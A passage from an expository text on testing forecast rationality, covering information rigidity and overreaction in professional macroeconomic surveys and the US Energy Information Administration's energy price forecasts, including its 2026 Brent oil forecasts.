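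Some forecasters report the median or the most likely value (the mode) instead of the mean. If a median forecast is rational, the outcome is above it half the time, whatever the forecaster knew when making it. Timo Dimitriadis, Andrew Patton and Patrick Schmidt developed a test for researchers who do not know which measure a forecaster used. It checks whether the forecast is rational as a mean, median, mode or weighted combination of the three. If the forecaster's distribution is symmetric, the three measures coincide and researchers cannot tell from the data which one the forecaster used, so the test has to work even when the weights are unknown. American consumers' forecasts of their own incomes failed the test as means and medians but passed as modes.

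Central banks also publish quantiles, such as the rate that they think inflation has a 90 per cent chance of not exceeding. These forecasts need different tests because rational revisions of a quantile are predictable. Suppose that the three shocks in the 400-cent market are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 cents. The 90 per cent quantile starts about 22 cents above the mean, because three shocks are still to come. After one month it is about 18 cents above the updated mean, after two months about 13 cents, and at the end the price is known. The forecaster should therefore expect to lower the quantile by about 4 cents in the first month and 5 in the second.

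The outcome should still fall below the forecast 90 per cent quantile nine times in ten, at every horizon and whatever the forecast value. Jack Fosten, Daniel Gutknecht and Marc-Oliver Pohle used this condition to build a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression for quantiles, which allows several horizons and quantiles to be tested together.

### Measuring the departures from rationality

A rejection does not show how far the forecasts are from rational ones, and the bounds often disagree with one another, as they did for the Greenbook. Goodwin and Tian (2017), in *A State Space Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts*, preferred to estimate the parts of each forecast:

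forecast = outcome − later news + bias + noise.

The later news is information a rational forecaster could not have had. The bias is constant at each horizon, and the noise is unrelated to the outcome. News makes revisions move with the outcome, whereas noise only makes them larger. Noise also makes successive revisions go in opposite directions, as a forecaster's hunches do.

This helps to explain mixed test results. Goodwin and Tian show that some of Patton and Timmermann's patterns, such as the order of the covariances between forecasts, hold under any amount of such noise, but that noise can violate the covariance bound and the rule on squared revisions. They found both news and noise in forecasts of Melbourne's daily maximum temperature made up to 14 days ahead, with news dominating the revisions in the last week. The most information arrived six days ahead, so that would be a sensible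 time for a farmer to start relying on the forecast.

Hurn, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multi‐horizon Forecasts*, estimated a similar model that includes rational forecasts as a special case. They combined forecasts of one date made at different times with forecasts of different dates made at one time, since both are necessary to separate the parts. Because the variance of the noise cannot be negative, rationality lies at the edge of the possible values, where ordinary tests are unreliable. Their test avoids this problem. They applied the method to forecasts of American GDP growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found departures from rationality at every horizon, larger at longer horizons. To the extent that these departures are noise, the noise grows with the horizon, and the squared-error bound almost never detected that kind of noise in Patton and Timmermann's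 simulations.

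## The Survey of Professional Forecasters: slow averages and overreacting individuals

About 40 forecasters now answer each quarterly round of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, formerly the ASA-NBER survey, in which Keane and Runkle did not reject rationality. Researchers can follow each person from one round to the next and calculate revisions for individuals as well as for the average. Economists who have done so mostly find that when news arrives, the average forecast moves too little, while the typical individual's forecast moves too far.

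### From a slope to a degree of rigidity

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko made the average forecast's slowness measurable. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2015, ran the regression

forecast error = a + b × latest revision + residual,

with the average forecast on both sides. They describe it as a special case of the usual test, in which researchers regress errors on anything known when the forecast was made. The new part was a theory of what b measures. If everyone is rational and has the same information, b is zero. In two popular theories of information rigidity, b is positive and depends only on how slowly forecasters take in news.

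In the first theory, sticky information, a share q of forecasters learn nothing new in a given quarter and repeat their old forecast. The others learn everything and give the rational forecast, m. Chance decides who misses out, so the forecasts of those who do are, on average, last quarter's average forecast. If f is the new average and f′ the old one, then

f = (1 − q)m + qf′, and therefore m − f = [q/(1 − q)] × (f − f′).

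The average error is m − f plus Y − m, which nobody can predict. The slope b is therefore q/(1 − q), the share of forecasters who did not update divided by the share who did.

The half-speed forecaster in the 400-cent market follows the same formula with q equal to one half. This gives a b of 1, which is correct because that forecaster's expected error always equals the last revision.

In the second theory, noisy information, everyone updates every quarter but sees only a private, noisy signal of the truth. Each forecaster moves a fraction G of the way from the old forecast to the signal. G, called the Kalman gain, is the weight that minimises the expected squared error. Private noise cancels across many forecasters, so the average forecast is G times the truth plus (1 − G) times the old average. This is the sticky formula with 1 − G in place of q, so b is (1 − G)/G. Shared noise does not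 cancel. A mistake in an official release, for example, moves everybody's revision and error in opposite directions, which pushes the estimate of b down.

For inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. The implied rigidity, b/(1 + b), is 0.55. Under sticky information, forecasters would update every six to seven months on average, and under noisy information they would put a little less than half the weight on new information. The estimate is not very precise, and the range within two standard errors runs from under four months between updates to almost ten.

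Both theories also imply that the revision captures everything predictable about the average error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that past inflation, interest rates, oil prices and unemployment could each predict the errors, but only unemployment still could once they controlled for the revision. They argue that using theory to choose the explanatory variable in advance also keeps researchers from trying variables until one predicts the errors by chance.

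If information is sticky, forecasters learn everything at once when they update, so the slope should be the same for every variable. If information is noisy, the slope should be lower for variables that are persistent or easy to observe. Coibion and Gorodnichenko favoured noisy information because they found that slopes did vary, and that persistence and noise accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the variation across countries and variables in the Consensus Economics survey.

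Deliberate smoothing gives the same regression, with b equal to c, the penalty for a revision relative to that for an error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko answer that the expectations of consumers and financial markets, which are not formed to impress clients, show similar results. The changes in rigidity over time also suggest that it comes more from limited attention than from concern for reputation. Rigidity fell during the turbulent 1970s, reached its lowest point around 1983–84 and rose in the calmer years that followed. It almost disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which every forecaster would have noticed.

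### How rational people produce a predictable average

The 400-cent market shows how this happens. One half-informed forecaster learns only s₁ and the other only s₂, so their errors are s₂ + s₃ and s₁ + s₃. Neither forecaster's revision helps predict their own error. But the average forecast is revised by (s₁ + s₂)/2 and has an error of (s₁ + s₂)/2 + s₃, so b is 1. Anyone who sees the average rise by 10 cents should expect the price to end 10 cents above the new average.

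Neither forecaster could have used this, because neither knew the other's revision when forecasting. But all forecasters know their own revisions. Under squared-error loss, regressing a rational forecaster's errors on their own revisions should therefore give a slope of zero, however little that person knows. A positive slope for the average forecast shows only that forecasters do not all have full information, whereas a nonzero slope for individuals is evidence against rationality. The individual slope is positive if people respond too little to their own information and negative if they respond too much. Someone who adds 15 cents for every 10-cent shock, and takes the extra 5 back a month later, has a slope of −0.30.

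### Twenty-two series

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on both average and individual forecasts. They used 22 series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and from Blue Chip, which names its panellists. The longest series starts in 1968, and all end in 2016. The forecast horizon was three quarters, and they compared macroeconomic forecasts with the first official release. The table shows about half of the series.

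| Series | Average forecast | Individuals, pooled | Median individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator inflation (SPF) | 1.41 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Consumer price inflation (SPF) | 0.29 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Real GDP (SPF) | 0.44 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| Real GDP (Blue Chip) | 0.57 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Federal government spending (SPF) | −0.43 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment (SPF) | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Three-month Treasury rate (SPF) | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
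| Three-month Treasury rate (Blue Chip) | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate (SPF) | −0.02 | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate (Blue Chip) | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| AAA corporate bond rate (SPF) | −0.01 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| AAA corporate bond rate (Blue Chip) | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.27 |

For the average forecast, the slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so at the 5 per cent level in nine. For individuals, it was negative in 14 series and significantly so in eight. The pooled individual slope was below the slope for the average in all 22 series, as one would expect if forecasters have different information, whatever other errors they make. The 22 series amount to fewer than 22 independent tests, because four variables appear in both surveys and interest rates tend to move together.

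The clear exceptions were unemployment and short-term interest rates, where individuals underreacted significantly. The evidence on the GDP deflator, the most studied series, is mixed. The pooled slope was 0.18, while the median forecaster's slope was −0.11. Pooling can raise the slope because habitual optimists tend to receive disappointing news, revise down and still end up too high. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found a pronounced negative relationship for individual forecasts of the deflator in the same survey, and the same relationship for other variables, other horizons and the euro area. Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, instead concluded from the individual answers that people significantly underreact to new information.

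Random noise in the forecasts could also produce negative slopes. If a forecaster's figure is too high by accident, the revision rises and the error falls by the same amount. When every forecast contains new, independent noise with the same variance as the news, the slope is −0.33, about the same as for the forecaster who moves 15 cents on a 10-cent shock. To avoid this problem, Bordalo and colleagues regressed the error for one quarter on the revision for a different quarter, and the slopes were still strongly negative. This rules out slips in single numbers, but not a passing mood that affects all of a forecaster's figures at once.

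Comparing the two surveys also helps show whether forecasters protect their reputations, because Blue Chip names its forecasters and the SPF does not. The slopes were much the same in both surveys for the three-month rate, the ten-year rate and AAA bonds. They differed for real GDP, but the Blue Chip series for it starts only in 1999. Forecasters who shaded their forecasts towards the consensus, or smoothed them, would underreact. Those who wanted to stand out would overreact, but an anonymous forecaster seems to have little to gain from standing out.

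### Exaggerating the news

Bordalo and colleagues explain both results with diagnostic expectations, a theory based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on representativeness. People judge a future outcome by how much more likely the latest news has made it, and so overrate outcomes that have become likelier but are still improbable. The forecast becomes

old rational forecast + (1 + θ) × G × (signal − old rational forecast),

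where θ measures the exaggeration and is zero for a rational forecaster. Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ at about 0.5 on average, so people react 50 per cent more than they should.

Suppose signals are noisy enough for G to be 0.4. If a signal is 10 cents above the old forecast, the rational response is to raise the forecast by 4 cents. A diagnostic forecaster raises it by 6, which is an overreaction. But if the truth is 10 cents above the old forecast and the noise cancels across the panel, the average forecast also rises by 6 cents, which leaves it 4 cents too low. The average underreacts as long as (1 + θ)G is below one.

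The theory implies an individual slope of

b = −θ(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²],

where ρ is the persistence of the series. Persistence should make overreaction look weaker, and Bordalo and colleagues found that it did. In the formula, however, the effect is small. With θ at 0.5, the slope only goes from −0.33 for a series with no persistence to −0.30 for one with full persistence, while the pooled estimates run from −0.59 to 0.34. To match this range, θ has to differ between series, and for the positive slopes it would have to be negative. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot account for the underreaction of individuals to short-term interest rates.

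### Trusting one's own information too much

Broer and Kohlhas prefer overconfidence as the explanation. Forecasters who overestimate the accuracy of their private signals give those signals too much weight, which produces the same 6-cent move. A diagnostic forecaster also exaggerates public news, but an overconfident one does not. Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters overreacted to some public signals, such as the previous survey's average forecast, and underreacted to others.

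Broer and Kohlhas explain the mixture by assuming that forecasters also underrate other people's information. Such forecasters distrust any public figure that reflects what others know, and so underreact to it. But they also expect the figure to respond weakly to events, so when it does move, they infer that something big must have happened and overreact. Either effect can be larger. This flexibility makes the theory easy to fit, so it helps that Broer and Kohlhas found direct signs of overconfidence in the probability distributions that forecasters report alongside their point forecasts.

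Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in the working paper *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, isolate public news more cleanly. The survey form prints the latest official figure for each variable beside the spaces for the new forecasts, so a forecaster can hardly miss it. Each forecaster's public news is that figure minus the forecast they made of it a quarter earlier. If the official figure for growth is 3 per cent, a forecaster who had expected 2 has received one percentage point of news, and one who had expected 3 has received none.

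Adam and colleagues used these differences for 14 variables to split each revision into a part due to public news, a part due to the forecaster's earlier beliefs, and a remainder. They regressed forecast errors on the three parts, none of which should predict the errors of a rational forecaster. Forecasters overreacted to the remainder for almost all variables and horizons. They held too firmly to their earlier beliefs for every variable at every horizon. They underreacted to public news for most variables but overreacted for some.

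Overconfidence in private information can explain all three. Forecasters who overrate today's private signal also overrated the earlier signals that formed their beliefs, so they give too little weight to the official figures. In the estimated model, forecasters think the noise in their private information has a standard deviation between a fifth and a half of its true size. Using another method, Kučinskas and Peters (2018) similarly found in *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation* that inflation forecasters underreact to shocks that affect everyone and overreact to shocks specific to them.

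The weak point is the remainder, which contains everything the researchers could not explain, including careless or random changes. Adam and colleagues showed that individual errors would have been smaller if forecasters had used the average private signal instead of their own. That supports overconfidence, but averaging would also have reduced errors by removing random changes.

### Forgetting, and a laboratory test

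Revisions are unpredictable only if forecasters retain what they know as they learn more. Sung (2022), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, drops this condition and models forecasters who have both a noisy view of the news and a noisy memory of what they knew before. A forecaster who remembers last quarter's reasoning less clearly should rely more on this quarter's news. The forecast is the best one given what the forecaster remembers, but a researcher with the old forecasts on file will find that it moved too far.

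The average forecast adjusts slowly because news is noisy, and individuals overreact because their memory is noisy. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's method therefore understates how hard it is to absorb news, because poor memory makes revisions larger and hides some of the slowness. Sung estimates that the limits on processing outside information are twice as tight as their method implies. Professional forecasters can look up their last forecast, so the theory has to be about memory of the knowledge and judgement behind it, which are harder to record.

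Researchers who use surveys can't be sure what forecasters knew or how the economy really works. Hassan Afrouzi, Spencer Kwon, Augustin Landier, Yueran Ma and David Thesmar avoided both problems in an experiment published in 2023, in which participants saw past values of a computer-generated series and forecast the next ones. Because the researchers had chosen the process that generated the series, they could calculate the rational forecast exactly. For example, if half of any deviation from the mean carries over to the next period, the rational forecast after a value 10 points above the mean is 5 points above it for the next period and 2.5 points above it for the one after.

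Participants overreacted to the most recent value, more strongly when the series was less persistent and when they forecast further ahead. No one in the experiment had private information or clients, so neither overconfidence in private signals nor reputation can be the cause. Afrouzi and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of processing past data, which leads people to rely too much on the latest observation. Sung gives a similar explanation and notes that participants' long-run expectations kept moving even though the trend was stable. However, the participants were not professional forecasters with models and colleagues, and they had to work out the process from the values they saw.

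### The cost of changing a forecast

Baley and Turen (2024) argue in *Lumpy Forecasts* that much of the apparent overreaction comes from forecasters who have sensible beliefs but do not always publish them. They use forecasts of annual American inflation from 2010 to 2019, which about 100 forecasters a year gave to Bloomberg. Subscribers can see each forecaster's name and latest figure at any time. In an average month only 43 per cent of forecasters changed their figure, by an average of a quarter of a percentage point. Forecasters revised less often as the year went on, although new price data kept arriving, and some changed their longer-term forecast but not this year's. They were also more likely to revise when they were far from the consensus.

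Baley and Turen built a model with a fixed cost of revising and a penalty for straying from the consensus, and it reproduces both these patterns and the overreaction. The measured overreaction in the survey shrank when they removed the months without a revision and then the influence of the consensus.

Waiting does not cause overreaction on its own, though. Suppose a forecaster in the 400-cent market ignores s₁ in the first month and adds both shocks in the second. The revision, s₁ + s₂, may be large, but the remaining error is s₃, so the slope is zero. Leaning towards the consensus makes individuals underreact, as Bordalo and colleagues showed. The negative slopes must therefore come from how the parts of the model combine, which is harder to check.

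The explanation also fits the Survey of Professional Forecasters poorly. If 43 per cent of forecasters revise each month and the months are independent, about 18 per cent will have the same forecast after a quarter. According to Bordalo and colleagues, only 5 per cent of forecasters in the survey leave their deflator forecast unchanged from one quarter to the next, and only 2 per cent leave their real GDP forecast unchanged. Sticky information fits these figures even worse, because it would require about 55 per cent to leave their forecasts unchanged.

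### Forecasters who do not know the process

All these explanations compare forecasters with someone who already knows how the economy works. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) point out in *Learning About the Long Run* that nobody has this knowledge, so a rational forecaster has to learn it from the data. For some features of the economy, this can take longer than a career.

Suppose an interest rate has just risen 10 points above its usual level. A forecaster who believes that half of any rise fades by the next period will raise the forecast by 5 points. If the rise is permanent, that forecast will be 5 points too low, and a researcher will record underreaction. Another forecaster, who believes the rise is permanent, will raise the forecast by the full 10 points. If half the rise fades, that forecast will be 5 points too high, and the researcher will record overreaction. Both forecasters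 may have used their information well.

Farmer and colleagues applied this idea to the three-month Treasury rate, for which the average forecasts in the survey have slopes of 0.23, 0.34 and 0.62 at horizons of one, two and three quarters. They simulated forecasters who treat the rate as the sum of a permanent component and one that fades, and who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule from 1951 onwards. In 1951 these forecasters thought large permanent changes were unlikely, which was reasonable after generations of stable rates under the gold standard. Interest rates then rose for three decades and fell for four. The simulated forecasts have the same bias, correlated errors and underreaction as the real ones. After 70 years of data, the simulated forecasters' beliefs were still far from the truth.

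This success came partly from the method, because Farmer and colleagues searched for the initial beliefs that best reproduced the anomalies, though the beliefs they found were broad and historically plausible. Starting with no particular belief would hardly have made the forecasts more accurate.

Learning fits forecasts of short-term interest rates, where individuals also underreact and diagnostic expectations fail. It is less useful for series without slow trends, because people learn those processes quickly. In its present form, it also does little to explain why individuals overreact when the average does not. Farmer and colleagues suggest that one could add diagnostic expectations to their model to explain this.

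### Slopes that change over time

If forecasters are learning about an economy that keeps changing, the slope should change too. Joshua Stillwagon's "Professional forecasters do not commit timeless errors", published in *Economics Letters*, tests this on deflator forecasts from 1969 to 2016, according to the newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026). Stillwagon used the data to estimate when the intercept and slope of the regression changed. With these changes allowed for, the average forecast underreacted only after 1999. In the earlier periods the slope was insignificant but the intercept was significant, so forecasters had been wrong in one direction for years at a time. Individual slopes were negative in every period.

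Pooling different periods in one regression can produce a misleading slope. Suppose forecasters expect too little inflation for ten years while mostly revising upwards, and then too much for ten years while mostly revising downwards. Even if errors and revisions are unrelated within each decade, high revisions go with positive errors across the two, so a regression with only one intercept has a positive slope. This would also help to explain why the pooled individual slope for the deflator was above zero in Bordalo and colleagues' table.

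Studies disagree about which years show the underreaction. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, an earlier post in the same newsletter, used deflator forecasts from 1970 to 2021 and attributed the positive slope mainly to the 1970s. In one of its three subsamples the slope was only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.14. The post used break dates chosen in advance, while Stillwagon estimated them, and the 1970s may count as underreaction or as a run of one-sided errors depending on where the breaks fall. Either way, the slope of 1.23 was not stable over time.

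Stillwagon's coefficients are clearer evidence against a constant bias in the average forecast than against overreaction, which was present throughout. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) derived the implications of diagnostic expectations and rational expectations for the regression, in eight versions, and concluded that the instability of the individual slopes contradicts all of them.

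### Could anyone have used the slope?

A slope estimated from 50 years of data uses information that no forecaster had at the time, so Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, re-estimated the slope every quarter using only the data available by then. They started with 40 quarters of data and used each estimate to correct the next forecast. If the predictability is real and lasting, the corrected forecasts should be more accurate than the originals.

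The table shows the percentage by which each of three corrections reduced the mean squared error of forecasts three quarters ahead. A negative number means the correction made the forecasts worse.

| Variable | Average forecast, corrected by its revision | Individual forecasts, corrected by own revision | Individual forecasts, corrected by earlier distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator inflation | −2.3 | 0.7 | 14.1 |
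| Consumer price inflation | 1.5 | −0.3 | 3.4 |
| Real GDP | −11.9 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Unemployment | −25.1 | −11.4 | 1.3 |
| Consumption | −3.1 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Federal government spending | −1.2 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Federal funds rate | 20.3 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.1 | −0.3 | 6.9 |

Using Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression to correct the average forecast made it worse for nine of 12 economic variables. When the pandemic struck in 2020, for example, forecasters cut their growth forecasts, and the correction for underreaction cut them further just before the economy rebounded. For the deflator, even the regression's fit within the sample came largely from a short period around 1975 and from the years after 2020.

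Short-term interest rates were an exception, with squared errors up to 21 per cent smaller. Eva and Winkler attribute this mainly to forecasters who kept expecting rates to stop falling, since correcting for the average past error improved the forecasts of every interest rate they tested. For the federal funds rate, however, that correction improved the forecasts by only 6 per cent, against 20 per cent for the correction by revisions. Slow adjustment therefore seems to have been a separate problem.

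A correction's failure to improve forecasts out of sample is weaker evidence for rationality than it appears. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's slope had a standard error of 0.50 even with four decades of data, so an estimate from the first ten years will be imprecise, and correcting forecasts with an imprecise slope adds errors even when the true slope is positive. Eva and Winkler accept that their test is less sensitive, but think instability is the more likely reason for the failure. In any case, no forecaster could have corrected the average while filling in the survey, because that quarter's average was not yet available.

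Correcting forecasts using each person's own revision, which that person knew, helped for some variables but not others, so overreaction to one's own news is common but not universal. The third correction worked for all 23 variables that Eva and Winkler tested, and its gains built up steadily over the years. It uses only the gap between a person's earlier forecast and the average of the same survey round. Forecasters who had been above the average tended to be too high again, which fits Adam and colleagues' finding that people cling to their earlier beliefs. Forecasters could have made this correction themselves, because the organisers publish each average before the next survey.

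## US government energy price forecasts

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, forecasts the prices, production and consumption of the main fuels. Companies, investors and other government agencies use its forecasts in their planning. Garratt, Petrella and Zhang (2022) point out in *Asymmetry and Interdependence when Evaluating U.S. Energy Information Administration Forecasts* that these users often assume EIA considers it equally bad to forecast too high or too low.

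EIA publishes its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* every month, with forecasts up to the end of the following calendar year, so it forecasts each year's average price 24 times, starting in January of the year before. According to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for October, no other government official has to approve the forecasts. For that edition, EIA fixed its model's inputs on 1 October and published on 6 October, so the forecast leaves out an announcement by the G7 governments on 2 October. A researcher who dates the forecast by its publication would wrongly assume that EIA had that news.

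The *Annual Energy Outlook* looks decades ahead. Its main scenario, the reference case, assumes that current laws and regulations stay as they are, so an error may only mean that they changed. Federal Reserve forecasts that assume an interest rate have the same problem. In 2020 EIA compared reference cases with outcomes from 1994 to 2019 and, according to Garratt and colleagues, found that the agency had overestimated more than half of 25 variables.

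The monthly forecasts also depend on assumptions, which EIA explains in the text, but few readers may notice them. When EIA (2016) surveyed more than 3,400 users, about two thirds were most interested in the data tables and only 4 per cent in the text.

### The price of Brent in 2026

Brent is a North Sea crude oil whose price serves as the international benchmark. EIA first forecast Brent's 2026 average price in January 2025, at $66 a barrel, because it expected production to grow faster than demand (*Short-Term Energy Outlook*, 2025). The exact figure was $66.46, which EIA kept in February (Rigzone, *USA EIA Reveals Latest Brent Oil Price Forecasts*, 2025). In May, EIA (2025) expected lower prices than before because of trade policy and oil production. It cut the forecast by about $7 in August (Commersant.ge, *EIA cuts Brent oil price forecast for 2025 and 2026*, 2025). The forecast then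 rose slowly, to $55.08 in December (Rigzone, *EIA Ups Brent Price Forecast, Still Sees Drop in 2026*, 2025) and $56 in January 2026 (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *EIA publishes January STEO*, 2026). It reached $58 in February 2026, when EIA (2026) still expected oil stocks to keep growing.

Then war in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most Persian Gulf oil. By 9 March Brent was at $94, up about 50 per cent since the start of the year, and the next day EIA raised its 2026 forecast to $79. A month later the forecast was $96, as Rigzone's *EIA Boosts 2026 Brent Oil Price Projection to $96* (2026) reports.

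| Outlook | Forecast for 2026 ($ a barrel) | Revision ($) |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | 66.46 | 0 |
| July 2025 | 58.48 | −7.98 since February |
| August 2025 | 51.43 | −7.05 |
| October 2025 | 52.16 | +0.73 since August |
| November 2025 | 54.92 | +2.76 |
| December 2025 | 55.08 | +0.16 |
| January 2026 | 56 | about +1 |
| February 2026 | 58 | about +2 |
| March 2026 | 78.84 | about +21 |
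| April 2026 | 96.00 | +17.16 |
| May 2026 | 94.85 | −1.15 |
| June 2026 | 95 | about 0 |
| July 2026 | 82 | about −13 |
| August 2026 | 87 | about +5 |
| September 2026 | 91 | about +4 |
| October 2026 | 96.32 | about +5 |
| November 2026 | 97.44 | +1.12 |

The jump in March is not evidence of irrationality. Suppose that in February a forecaster saw a 5 per cent chance of a war that would take the year's average to $96, and otherwise expected an average of $56. The mean is 0.95 × 56 + 0.05 × 96 = 58, which was EIA's forecast. If war comes, the forecast rises by $38, and if it doesn't, the forecast falls by $2. The expected revision is 0.05 × 38 − 0.95 × 2 = 0. A rational forecaster with these beliefs makes a small cut in 19 years out of 20 and a large increase in the other. Nobody can tell from the year of the increase alone whether 5 per cent was the right probability.

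Two large increases in a row look more like smoothing, but a lot happened between them. In March EIA expected the shut-in production to return gradually as ships began to use the strait again, with prices below $80 by the third quarter. Brent averaged $103 that month, and the strait stayed closed. In April EIA assumed that the conflict would not last beyond that month, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Hormuz closure and related production outages are key drivers* (2026). In May it assumed that the strait would stay closed until late that month, and its forecast fell slightly, to $94.85, according to Rigzone's *USA EIA Reveals Latest Oil Price Forecasts* (2026).

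EIA kept postponing the assumed recovery. In August it expected severe constraints to last through that month, and in September it expected them to last through the end of the year. This too can be rational. If a closure has an even chance of ending each month, however long it has lasted, it will last two more months on average, so the expected end date moves back a month for every month the closure continues. The price forecast then rises while the closure lasts and drops sharply when it ends. EIA did cut its forecast from $95 to $82 in July, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June and Brent fell as low as $69, as the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reported in *美国能源信息署预计2026年布伦特原油价格82美元/桶* (2026). Attacks on ships resumed on 7 July, the day EIA published the forecast.

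EIA's forecasts would be too low on average if they assumed the most likely end date instead of averaging over the possible ones. In the even-chance example, the most likely end is always the coming month, but the average is two months away. Forecasts that left out an unlikely war altogether would also be too low on average.

Nordhaus's regression of each revision on the one before gives a λ of about 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.3, for the monthly revisions from November 2025 to November 2026. Leaving out the pair of March and April 2026 revisions changes λ to about −0.1. The forecast errors contain even less independent information than the revisions. If the year's average comes out near $97, every forecast in the table up to February 2026 will have been about $30 to $46 too low, almost entirely because of a single event.

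Only one revision in the sequence might count against EIA, and it is small. In November 2025 EIA raised the forecast by $2.76, partly because of new sanctions on Russia and partly because it now thought China's stockpiling was supporting prices more than it had assumed. China had been stockpiling since January, but EIA described its estimate of the Chinese purchases as highly uncertain, and forecasters may need months to learn what an unreliable figure means.

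Revisions to an annual average also shrink as the year goes on because fewer months remain to be forecast. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti* (2026), Brent averaged $124 in October and EIA expected about $100 for the rest of the year. A $10 surprise in both November and December would move the annual average by less than $2, whereas in March a lasting $10 rise would have moved it by more than $8. A researcher who pools revisions from many years has to allow for this, or the spring revisions will dominate the result.

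### Testing what the longer forecast adds

EIA publishes forecasts for several quarters at once, and a user may wonder whether those for distant quarters contain anything that the nearest one does not. Vuchelen and Gutierrez devised a test for this in 2005, for the OECD's forecasts of economic growth. Call the forecast for the next quarter F₁ and the forecast for the quarter after that F₂, both made on the same day. The longer forecast is the shorter one plus a predicted change:

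F₂ = F₁ + (F₂ − F₁).

The researcher gives the two pieces separate slopes in a regression of the later quarter's outcome, Y₂:

Y₂ = θ + κF₁ + γ(F₂ − F₁) + u.

If γ is zero, the predicted change adds no information, and F₁ is just as useful a forecast for the later quarter as F₂. If F₂ is rational, its error is uncorrelated with both F₁ and the predicted change, so θ is zero and both slopes are one. A nonzero γ is therefore a much weaker requirement than rationality. A γ of 0.5, for example, means that the predicted change is informative but twice as large as it should be. If EIA forecast a gas price of $3.00 for the earlier quarter and $3.40 for the later one, a user should expect $3.20 for the later quarter.

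The slope of a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression can be close to 1 even when the predicted change between quarters is useless. Suppose that F₁ is an excellent guide to prices in both quarters and has a standard deviation of 100 cents over the years because the price level varies. The predicted changes are random numbers with a standard deviation of 10 cents. The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope for F₂ is then 10,000/(10,000 + 100), or 0.99, which almost no test would distinguish from 1. In the Vuchelen-Gutierrez regression, the coefficient on the predicted change, γ, is zero.

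*Evaluating information in multiple horizon forecasts* (Sanders, Manfredo and Boris, 2009) applied the test to the Department of Energy's quarterly price forecasts. The table shows how far ahead the forecasts still added information.

| Price | Longest informative forecast |
|---|---|
| Natural gas, electricity | four quarters (the longest tested) |
| Crude oil, gasoline, diesel | three quarters |
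| Coal | one quarter |

Seasonality may partly explain the result for natural gas and electricity. Gas prices usually rise in winter, when people heat their homes, so a forecaster who knows only the season can predict some of the change from one quarter to the next. For coal, the forecasts for two, three and four quarters ahead added no information to the one-quarter forecast, probably because power stations buy much of their coal on long contracts and the price changes slowly. If the price is nearly a random walk, meaning that its changes are unpredictable, the rational forecast is the same for every quarter. Forecasters who predicted changes anyway only added noise, and users would have done better to use the one-quarter forecast for the later quarters too.

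### The longest informative horizon

The Vuchelen-Gutierrez test compares a forecast with the next shorter one. Another approach is to compare it with no information at all, and to find the longest horizon at which it still does better. The simplest uninformed forecast is the outcome's long-run mean, whose mean squared error is the variance of the outcome. If the forecasts have the right average,

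mean squared error = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(f, Y),

and this is smaller than Var(Y) only when Cov(f, Y)/Var(f) is above one half. That ratio is the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope, so a forecast is informative in this sense if its slope exceeds one half. The forecaster in the 400-cent market who moves 20 cents for every 10-cent shock is exactly on this border in month 1, with a mean squared error of 300. Someone who always says 400 does just as well.

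In *The Predictive Content of U.S. Energy Information Administration Oil Market Forecasts*, a University of Turin working paper, Garratt, Petrella and Zhang (2026) examined how far ahead EIA's forecasts of oil demand, supply, inventories and prices are informative, for the world and for the United States. The U.S. forecasts were consistently more informative than the global ones, and for most U.S. variables were informative up to six quarters ahead. They attribute the forecasts' informativeness to EIA's ability to follow changing market conditions and, mainly at short horizons, its use of information beyond simply extending the trend.

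The six quarters apply to most of the American variables, not specifically to prices, which are harder to forecast than quantities. Garratt and colleagues (2022) compared EIA's forecasts of the world oil market with random-walk forecasts for 1983–2019. By mean squared error, EIA did well, particularly at short horizons, but noticeably worse for the oil price than for the other variables. Choosing a benchmark is also harder for prices because oil has no stable long-run mean. A forecaster who predicts the price better than its 30-year average does may know nothing beyond the current price.

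*An evaluation of EIA gasoline price predictions* (2022) covers EIA's monthly forecasts for 2005–2021 at horizons of one, three, six, nine and twelve months. The forecasts were not significantly too high or too low on average, and they generally beat both a random walk and a benchmark based on EIA's estimate for the current month. Retail gasoline prices are easier to forecast than crude oil prices because they include fairly stable taxes and costs and follow crude prices with a delay.

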